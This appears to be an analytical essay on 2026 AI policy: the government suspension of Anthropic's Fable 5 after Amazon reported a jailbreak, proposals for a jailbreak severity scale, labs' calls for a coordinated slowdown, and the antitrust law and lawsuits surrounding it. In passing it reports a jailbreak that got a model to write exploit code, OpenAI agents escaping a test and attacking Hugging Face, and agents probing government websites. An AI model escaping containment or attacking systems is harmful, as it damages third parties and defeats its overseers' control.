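In June, Amazon contributed to the biggest interruption Anthropic's business had suffered. On June 9, Anthropic had released two versions of its newest model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for the general public. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a few trusted organizations, which could use it to find and fix software weaknesses. According to a source in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), Anthropic had told the government about the release several times, and the government had not objected.

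Amazon's researchers then found a jailbreak, a way of prompting Fable that got past its safeguards. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon promptly told Anthropic. On June 11, Jassy mentioned the finding to White House officials during a call scheduled about something else. They encouraged him to tell the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and he did so the same day, adding that he was concerned about the cyber capabilities of all the labs' frontier models. Axios reports that at least five other companies contacted officials that evening or the next morning.

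On June 12, officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model, then gave it 90 minutes to do so. The formal order arrived at 5:21 p.m., according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The order used export controls to bar all foreign nationals from both models, including those who worked for Anthropic. The company couldn't check its users' nationality, so it cut off everyone by about 10 p.m.

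According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the government let some American organizations use Mythos again on June 26 and lifted the controls on June 30. Fable returned to Anthropic's own services on July 1, after about 18 days, and the company said access through the three clouds would follow as quickly as possible.

### Was it a false alarm?

Amazon's researchers had got Fable to find software weaknesses and write code that exploited one of them. Anthropic tested other models and reports that several less capable ones found the same weaknesses, and that every model it tested could write code to exploit that one. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but it also showed Amazon's report to Katie Moussouris, who runs a security company. She told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the report.

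David Sacks, a technology adviser to the administration, gave a different account, quoted in IBTimes UK's *Why Claude Fable 5 Was Banned Worldwide*. He said the warning came from a "highly credible trusted partner" of both Anthropic and the government, and that Amodei had refused to fix the problem or remove the model. The government could also reasonably worry that a safeguard that failed on a minor task might fail on a serious one.

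If Anthropic's tests are right, researchers could have obtained the same result as Amazon from models that nobody considered unusually dangerous, so Amazon's finding gave little reason to withdraw Fable and leave those models on sale.

### Amazon's motives and the effect on other labs

It is unclear why Amazon went to the government. Financial Express' *How an Amazon warning likely triggered US crackdown on Anthropic’s AI model* cites a Politico source who said officials had asked Amazon for feedback on the model. Amazon said only that governments often seek its advice on security risks. Amazon stood to lose from the withdrawal as a shareholder and reseller. But it also sells rival models on Bedrock, and AI Central's *Investor and Informant* points out that the order didn't affect them. Jassy's concern about every lab's models is some evidence that he wasn't simply trying to hurt a competitor.

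Amazon's call may also have mattered less than its timing suggests. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the National Security Agency was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable came out.

The government decided to restrict Fable, and Amazon's influence came from its researchers' knowledge of the model and Jassy's access to senior officials. Amazon didn't need its computing contract, its shares or its position as a reseller. But few outsiders have both the skill to find such a flaw and a chief executive who regularly talks to the White House. A lab that expects its cloud partners to report flaws to officials may let them test its models less, which would make real dangers harder to find.

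The government soon restrained a second lab, OpenAI, which agreed to release its new GPT-5.6 Sol model at first only to partners the administration had approved, according to Ghaffary and Eastland in *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model*. The two labs had made no agreement with each other, and neither could defect by selling to customers the government had ruled out.

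Outside suppliers were still free to sell. AI Central reports that the Chinese labs Zhipu and Moonshot released open-weight models within about a day of the order. They must have trained the models beforehand, but the order gave them a sales argument. Zhipu presented the order as proof that foreign customers couldn't rely on American models, and its shares closed 33 percent higher the following Monday.

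### A shared scale for jailbreaks

After the withdrawal, Anthropic began drafting a common way to judge jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other companies that had early access to Mythos. The draft scores a jailbreak on four questions:

- How much does it add to what people can do with existing tools?
- How many kinds of attack does it help with?
- How much work does it take to turn it into an attack?
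- How easily can others find it?

By these criteria, Amazon's finding would have scored low on the first question if Anthropic's tests were right, so a shared scale could prevent some false alarms. The cloud companies could go further and refuse to sell any model with a severe jailbreak until the lab fixed it. Each would then know what the others expected, and none would have to decide alone whether to drop a profitable product. They haven't announced such a rule, and because it would also apply to their own models, they might prefer a lenient one.

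Microsoft may already have put pressure on Anthropic in the other direction. Anthropic requires customers to let it keep their Fable data for 30 days to investigate jailbreaks, and it admits that this rule hurts it with customers. Windows Report's *Anthropic's Fable 5 & Mythos AI Banned After Amazon's Warning, Report Claims* says that Microsoft restricted access to Fable over the rule. Companies have good reasons to keep their data private, so Microsoft didn't necessarily want a less safe model. But a lab that loses cloud business over a safeguard has a reason to drop it, whatever the cloud company's motive.

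This is the most direct sign so far of a cloud company using its position as a customer to affect a lab's restraint, and it rests on a brief report. None of the three is known to have cut off a lab's computing power to enforce a pause, or to have made a slower pace a condition of investment. Their power to do either may shrink as the labs sign up more suppliers. Anthropic now rents computing power from SpaceXAI, a direct competitor, and from 2027 it can cancel that contract with 90 days' notice.

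## The 2026 attempt to agree on pace, and antitrust law

Many employees of AI labs have asked the labs to slow down, but no cloud company is known to have done so. *Pacing the Frontier*, a petition that AI workers published on July 28, 2026, argued that no lab could slow down alone. Within two months, the heads of four labs had endorsed slower progress, and four of their customers had sued them for it.

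### Amodei's plan and the other labs' replies

In an August post that The Code archived, Amodei wrote that Anthropic's preferred version of the letter's plan would slow only the very best models and leave alone the labs that were catching up. He published a fuller plan on September 12, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), and gave two reasons for urgency: recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of the next AI, and an incident in July. In that incident, hundreds of OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the internet.

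He thought the 2023 calls for a pause had made little sense because researchers could learn little about the dangers from the weak models of the time. He argued that even an extra year or two would now greatly reduce the risk if researchers used it well.

Under his plan, each lab would first admit embedded evaluators, which Anthropic promised to do at once. Labs in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Finally, democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones, starting with bans on narrow, obviously dangerous uses such as making biological weapons.

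The second step raises the antitrust questions. According to Holland & Knight, the labs might limit computing power for training, the way they structure training runs, or the use of AI to improve AI. Amodei admitted that some of this was "legally challenging". He wanted the government to mediate the labs' talks or at least issue "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", as quoted in CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*.

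A waiver for conversations may have broader effects than it appears to. Sellers in Fonseca and Normann's experimental markets needed only brief chats to raise their profits, and permission to talk about safety could likewise lead AI labs to coordinate on other things.

Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind expressed support on the same day. Two days later, Altman wrote that "we do not believe we need to wait for an antitrust exemption", in a post quoted by Tom's Hardware. The next day, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks, Stan reports.

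Altman and Amodei may not have disagreed about the law. A lab needs no antitrust exemption to admit evaluators or improve its safeguards, because it can do so without asking its rivals, but it can't limit the whole industry's pace by itself. Lehane's remark doesn't make clear which of these the three labs had been discussing.

### The administration's answer

President Trump called the idea that AI might destroy humanity a "HOAX". He told reporters that "whoever wins with AI wins," according to TheWrap's *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI*.

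The labs also approached Congress and federal regulators about an antitrust exemption. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* describes the proposed exemption as broad enough to allow a coordinated slowdown, well beyond a waiver for conversations. The administration used "moat-digging" to mean that the leading labs were trying to protect their position from competitors. Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson questioned the sincerity of companies that asked for safety regulation and antitrust exemptions together, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*.

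Congress was less united. Some senators had tried to add an AI antitrust exemption to the defense bill (Gold, 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*). If they had succeeded, the bill that sets policy for the military, one of the customers most eager for speed, would also have given the labs permission to slow down.

On September 29, Trump and the leaders of six technology companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, signed a voluntary White House accord. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. These might make each company safer, but none requires it to slow down. The accord also has no legal force, so a company that ignored it would risk only its reputation and the president's displeasure.

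### How much the labs slowed

By December, at least two labs had held back some of their work, at different times and for their own reasons. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning and slowed other development after the July incident. In September, the Associated Press reported that OpenAI had paused training of its latest models after its agents probed government websites. Anthropic delayed the pretraining of its next model from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that no incident had prompted the delay and that six weeks was "very substantial" when American labs are rarely more than a few months apart.

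Anthropic also moved dozens of engineers from capabilities work to safety and security, and was moving more than 100 others, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). The company now waits 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research aimed at more capable successors.

Developers kept releasing models, however. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* notes that Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei's first essay and two more models on November 9. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and November 18, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). New releases are a poor measure of current training, since a lab may have trained the models months earlier, but Google gave no public sign of holding back.

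None of this amounts to a shared restraint, because the labs announced no common limit that a rival could break. OpenAI had safety failures to fix, and Anthropic said it wanted better security before training a stronger model. Each might have done the same even if the other had not slowed down.

On November 30, a few hours after Amodei published his second essay, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed a flexible limit on how far AI may surpass people. A lab would have to show that it could manage the risks at one level before moving to the next. They suggested measuring progress by perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts the next piece of text. OpenAI's chief scientist conceded that labs calculate perplexity differently. Labs would have to agree on how to measure progress before they could agree on a limit, much as Stigler expected of firms that tried to coordinate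 their research. According to UA.News, OpenAI didn't explain what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

### Why a joint slowdown is hard to defend in court

Section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids contracts, combinations and conspiracies "in restraint of trade". Courts apply it only to unreasonable restraints, which they identify in two ways. Under the rule of reason, a court weighs an agreement's benefits to competition against its harms. Under the per se rule, it condemns the agreement without weighing them. The per se rule normally applies to price fixing and to agreements among competitors to limit output.

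A joint pause looks like a limit on output, because competitors agree to stop developing and releasing products. A lab that pauses alone doesn't violate Section 1, which requires an agreement. Labs could probably also legally share the cost of safety research if each still set its own timetable. Holland & Knight contrasts that arrangement with a promise to slow down together, which a court would view much less favorably.

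The deeper problem Felstead identifies is that the terms that make a pause work best also help a plaintiff prove that an agreement exists and what it requires. Under these terms, labs promise to notify one another of dangerous results, let others verify that they have stopped, and accept penalties for breaking the agreement. Labs that keep things informal to avoid creating such evidence find it harder to detect cheating. The law therefore pushes labs towards informal restraint, which is the least likely to last.

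In one version of Alaga and Schuett's scheme, each lab has a separate contract with the same auditor. This would be easier to defend, but Felstead warns that it might still function as a joint restraint, because one lab's failed test would also stop its competitors' work.

An agreement that escapes the per se rule might still be illegal. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an association of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids would lead to dangerous work. The Supreme Court called this argument "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". To the Court, it didn't matter whether low bids endangered the public, because Congress had decided in favor of competition, and an industry that wanted an exemption had to ask Congress for one.

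Felstead suggests that a court might treat AI more generously because the potential harm is catastrophic and would fall mostly on people who aren't party to any sale. The harm to outsiders is a weaker distinction than it appears, since a badly designed bridge can also kill people who never hired the engineer, and the association's argument was about them too. The labs would have to rely mainly on the scale of the danger and on strict limits to what they had agreed.

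*FTC v. Superior Court Trial Lawyers Association* (1990) is an awkward precedent for agreements to restrict use. Lawyers whom the city of Washington paid to defend poor clients jointly refused new cases until the city raised their fees. The Supreme Court held the boycott illegal per se, even though the lawyers argued that better pay would improve the defense of the poor. Labs that jointly refused the Pentagon a particular use could argue that, unlike the trial lawyers, they weren't asking for more money. The labs' lawyers would still hesitate to approve the kind of common front that employees of Google and OpenAI called for in February.

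The risk of being sued can undermine an agreement even if the labs would eventually win. Private plaintiffs can claim treble damages (three times their losses), and state attorneys general can sue even if the federal government doesn't. If each lab in the three-lab example expects restraint to cost it 10 a period in legal bills and damages, the critical discount factor rises from 0.67 to 0.83.

### What existing protection covers

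The National Cooperative Research and Production Act gives companies that do research together some protection, which Holland & Knight calls partial. Courts must judge their joint venture under the rule of reason, and if the companies have notified the authorities, a successful plaintiff can recover only actual damages. The act doesn't extend to terms that restrict the members' other research, unless those terms are needed to protect shared secrets. It could cover a joint safety laboratory, but it probably wouldn't cover a promise by each lab to train fewer models of its own.

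Companies can also ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, which states whether the department intends to challenge a proposed arrangement. Singh notes that the department issued several during the COVID-19 pandemic to let medical suppliers work together. But those suppliers wanted to increase the supply of protective equipment and medicine, whereas a pause reduces supply. A letter also doesn't prevent the department or private plaintiffs from suing later.

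Informal encouragement from officials offers even less protection. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940), oil companies that had bought surplus gasoline to support its price argued that government employees knew of the program. The Supreme Court held that tacit approval gave them no immunity. If a president wanted the labs to slow down together, a signing ceremony would therefore not be enough to protect them from antitrust liability.

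In February 2026, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission began an inquiry into new guidance on collaboration among competitors. According to Felstead, several commenters asked the agencies to protect safety work. Guidance could at least explain when the agencies would apply the rule of reason to a pause. That would help the labs' lawyers, although a court could disagree with the guidance. In November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked a group of contributors to choose between existing principles and special protection, which suggests that the question was still open.

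Labs can, however, lawfully lobby together. Since *Eastern Railroad Presidents Conference v. Noerr Motor Freight* (1961), companies have been free to campaign jointly for a law even if it would restrict competition. All the frontier labs could jointly ask Congress to slow them down, as long as they didn't agree with each other to slow down in the meantime.

Singh is mainly concerned about an existing arrangement, Project Glasswing. Anthropic formed this group of more than 40 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Amazon, and at first gave only them access to Mythos so that they could find and repair weaknesses in important software. Singh warns that smaller competitors had to wait for the same protection, and that a court could see the project as a collective refusal to deal with them. There may be good security reasons for a gradual release, but the restraint also gave the largest customers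 a head start. Such customers might therefore support restraint even if they don't care much about safety.

### Buist v. Anthropic

On September 18, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in federal court in California. They want to represent individuals in the United States who have bought subscriptions to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini since September 12, according to Arab48's *دعوى أميركية تتهم عمالقة الذكاء الاصطناعي بالتواطؤ لإبطاء التطوير* (2026). They argue that subscribers get less for their money if the companies agree to improve their products more slowly.

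The plaintiffs describe an agreement "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public", with Amodei's essay as the offer and the other executives' replies as the acceptance. They have no leaked emails or confidential witnesses. They cite Amodei's request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew of the legal risk, and Altman's refusal to wait for one as evidence that they went ahead anyway. If courts accept this reasoning, asking the government for permission will itself become risky, and labs will be less open about what they want to do.

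The executives endorsed an idea, however, without saying publicly how much any company would slow down or when. Under *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), plaintiffs must allege facts that suggest an agreement, not just similar behavior by competitors. Lehane's confirmation of several weeks of joint work may therefore help the plaintiffs more than the September 12 posts do.

The plaintiffs also have to show that they lost something, and the new models released in the autumn make that harder, at least for the first months. Proof that the labs really held back would help the plaintiffs, so it would help the labs in court to show that they kept racing. A lab that does slow down has a legal reason to stress that it acted alone, as Anthropic did in November, even if it would rather have reassured its rivals.

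The plaintiffs want treble damages and an injunction against joint limits on the pace of development, computing power, training or release dates. The injunction would leave each lab free to take its own safety measures. If the court granted it, Amodei's second step would require government action.

The case was still at an early stage that autumn. On November 8, The Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026) described a challenge to coordination among leading AI developers as a new lawsuit. No report of a ruling had appeared by early December, so the plaintiffs' account remains untested.

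### The case against an exemption

If every lab slows down equally, the leader stays in front. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the race when its chief executive proposed slowing it, and objects to letting the industry police itself. PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver* reports that some smaller technology companies also fear an antitrust waiver would strengthen the largest companies.

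To agree on pace, labs would have to exchange plans for chips, training runs and release dates. Companies could use the same information to keep prices high or divide up customers. An antitrust exemption would keep the courts from intervening, and unless Congress also created a supervisor, the labs would decide for themselves how much competition was safe. The carmakers who held back pollution controls also presented their arrangement as cooperation in the public interest.

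The critics' most persuasive point is that binding rules would make an exemption unnecessary. Companies that obey a law aren't conspiring, and a law can also bind companies that would never join a voluntary agreement. Amodei agrees, calling regulation of all American frontier labs "the most effective method of pacing" in a passage quoted in The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*. Labs that want rules can therefore ask the government for them without first seeking an exemption to write their own.

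The American Conservative opposes the rules too, because it expects the cost of complying to crush new companies, while established ones could absorb it. Amodei has tried to answer this objection by limiting who would have to comply. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes rules only for models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, and only if the developer earns more than $500 million from AI or spends more than $1 billion on AI research. This would exempt a start-up, but presumably not a challenger that spends heavily, such as SpaceXAI.

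Slowing only the best models would help challengers more. Leaders who accepted such a limit would let their followers catch up, as in Gan's model, rather than protect their own lead. But once the followers caught up, the restraint would last only if it bound them too. This version is the fairest to challengers, but it most needs the backing of law because a voluntary agreement can't guarantee that followers would be bound.

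A law would also give officials power they could misuse. According to Freedom Bunker, Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video start-up, complained that Amodei had written at length about aligning AI but not at all about aligning the regulator who could switch it off. The government's June order against Fable 5, which may have been a response to a minor flaw, somewhat supports his complaint.

### Whether rules would come in time

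Felstead considers a law the cleanest solution but also the least likely in the near term. He cites METR's finding that the length of software tasks that AI can complete doubles about every four months. At that rate, if Congress took two years to act, the length would double six times, a 64-fold increase. A rule designed around the models available at the start might not suit the ones in use by the time it passed.

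Congress already has proposals in front of it. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have a bill to ban superintelligent AI permanently, Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reports. Amodei's November essay set out milder principles for legislation:

- Labs would assess a model's risks before training it or using it internally.
- Government agencies or licensed auditors would test models, and a regulator could block dangerous ones.
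- Independent evaluators would work inside the labs.
- A powerful new model would have to wait 60 to 90 days before it could help build its successors.
- Labs would have to meet safety requirements before training or deploying models above certain levels of capability.

He would let states set stricter rules and leave companies liable for harm. This has been a sensitive subject for Anthropic. After someone leaked a bill it was promoting in October, one of its lobbyists promised to change the part on whether federal rules would override state law, according to UA.News.

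The waiting period would slow progress more directly than the other proposals. Suppose a lab finishes a new frontier model every four months and needs each one to build the next. A 90-day wait would lengthen the cycle to about seven months, while Anthropic's 14-day rule lengthens it to about four and a half. The real effect would be smaller, because researchers could keep working with older models during the wait.

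The risk of delay is a good reason not to simply wait for legislation, but it doesn't fully justify an antitrust exemption, because Congress would have to pass that too. Agencies can only issue guidance or decline to sue. An exemption might pass sooner because it is shorter and could be attached to a larger bill. If it doesn't, the measures labs can take quickly are mostly those each can take alone.

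A temporary exemption with a public official present might satisfy some critics. Hanley and Rao reject the labs' request but want a structure for safety talks until the federal government acts. But coordination might continue after the exemption expired, as it did after the chats ended in Fonseca and Normann's experiment. The official would therefore need to keep the labs from discussing prices or customers, starting at the first meeting.

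### The government as customer, enforcer and lawmaker

The US government would have to permit a joint slowdown, but it also buys AI, and its leaders have said they want to win the race. *Who gets to set AI's speed?*, in The New Indian Express, quotes Treasury Secretary Bessent as saying that "nothing else would matter" if China took the lead. Officials who want better models quickly have a reason to call any slowdown a cartel, whatever its merits. If they came to fear the technology, they might overlook a real cartel because it was useful to them.

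The administration's stated objections are about competition and China, and its interests as a customer may have played no part. Even so, its roles as antitrust enforcer and customer reinforce each other. In the three-lab example, *C* falls from 30 to 12.5 if restrained labs face both an expected legal cost of 10 a period and a boycott by a buyer with a quarter of demand. This raises the critical discount factor to 0.96.

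A mandate would reverse both effects by removing the antitrust problem and changing the payoffs directly through a fine. If a lab were fined 40 for each period in which it exceeded the limit, and inspectors caught every breach, defection would earn 30, no more than restraint. The labs then wouldn't need to threaten one another with a race. If inspectors caught only half of the breaches, the fine would have to be 80.

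The government could also buy only from labs that observed a waiting period and let evaluators confirm it. This seems easier to defend in court than a private agreement, since each lab would accept the government's terms separately, without promising anything to a competitor. Federal antitrust law also doesn't apply to the federal government. But the labs would still risk antitrust liability if they agreed among themselves which terms to accept.

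A cloud company that set such a condition would have to be more careful. In *Toys "R" Us v. FTC* (2000), an appeals court upheld a finding that a dominant toy retailer had organized an illegal agreement among its suppliers. Each toy maker agreed to restrict what it sold to discount warehouse clubs because the retailer assured it that the others would too. In a stag hunt, that kind of assurance is the most useful thing a large buyer could provide. A cloud company can probably set its own terms for each lab, but it would run a serious legal risk if it relayed promises from one lab to another.

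| Arrangement in the three-lab example | Agreement among labs to defend in court | Critical discount factor |
|---|---|---|
| Joint slowdown with an antitrust exemption | Yes, but exempt | 0.67 |
| Joint slowdown with expected legal costs of 10 a period | Yes | 0.83 |
| The same, with a hostile buyer that has a quarter of demand | Yes | 0.96 |
| Purchasing condition set by a buyer with 5 percent of demand | Not if each lab decides alone | 0.65 |
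| Purchasing condition set by a buyer with a quarter of demand | Not if each lab decides alone | 0.53 |
| Law with a fine of 40 a period and certain detection | No | 0 |

The rows on purchasing assume that the buyer always recognizes a lab that breaks the condition, and that the other labs respond by racing. Each lab can decide to race without an agreement.

A buyer with 5 percent of demand hardly changes the threshold. To have much effect, federal agencies would need to influence purchases well beyond their own, for instance by requiring contractors to buy from the same labs. Hegseth tried to use contractors this way against Anthropic, and Judge Lin ruled that he had exceeded his authority. A condition on pace would need a firmer legal basis than his order had, and one that covered most of the market would probably need further authorization from Congress.
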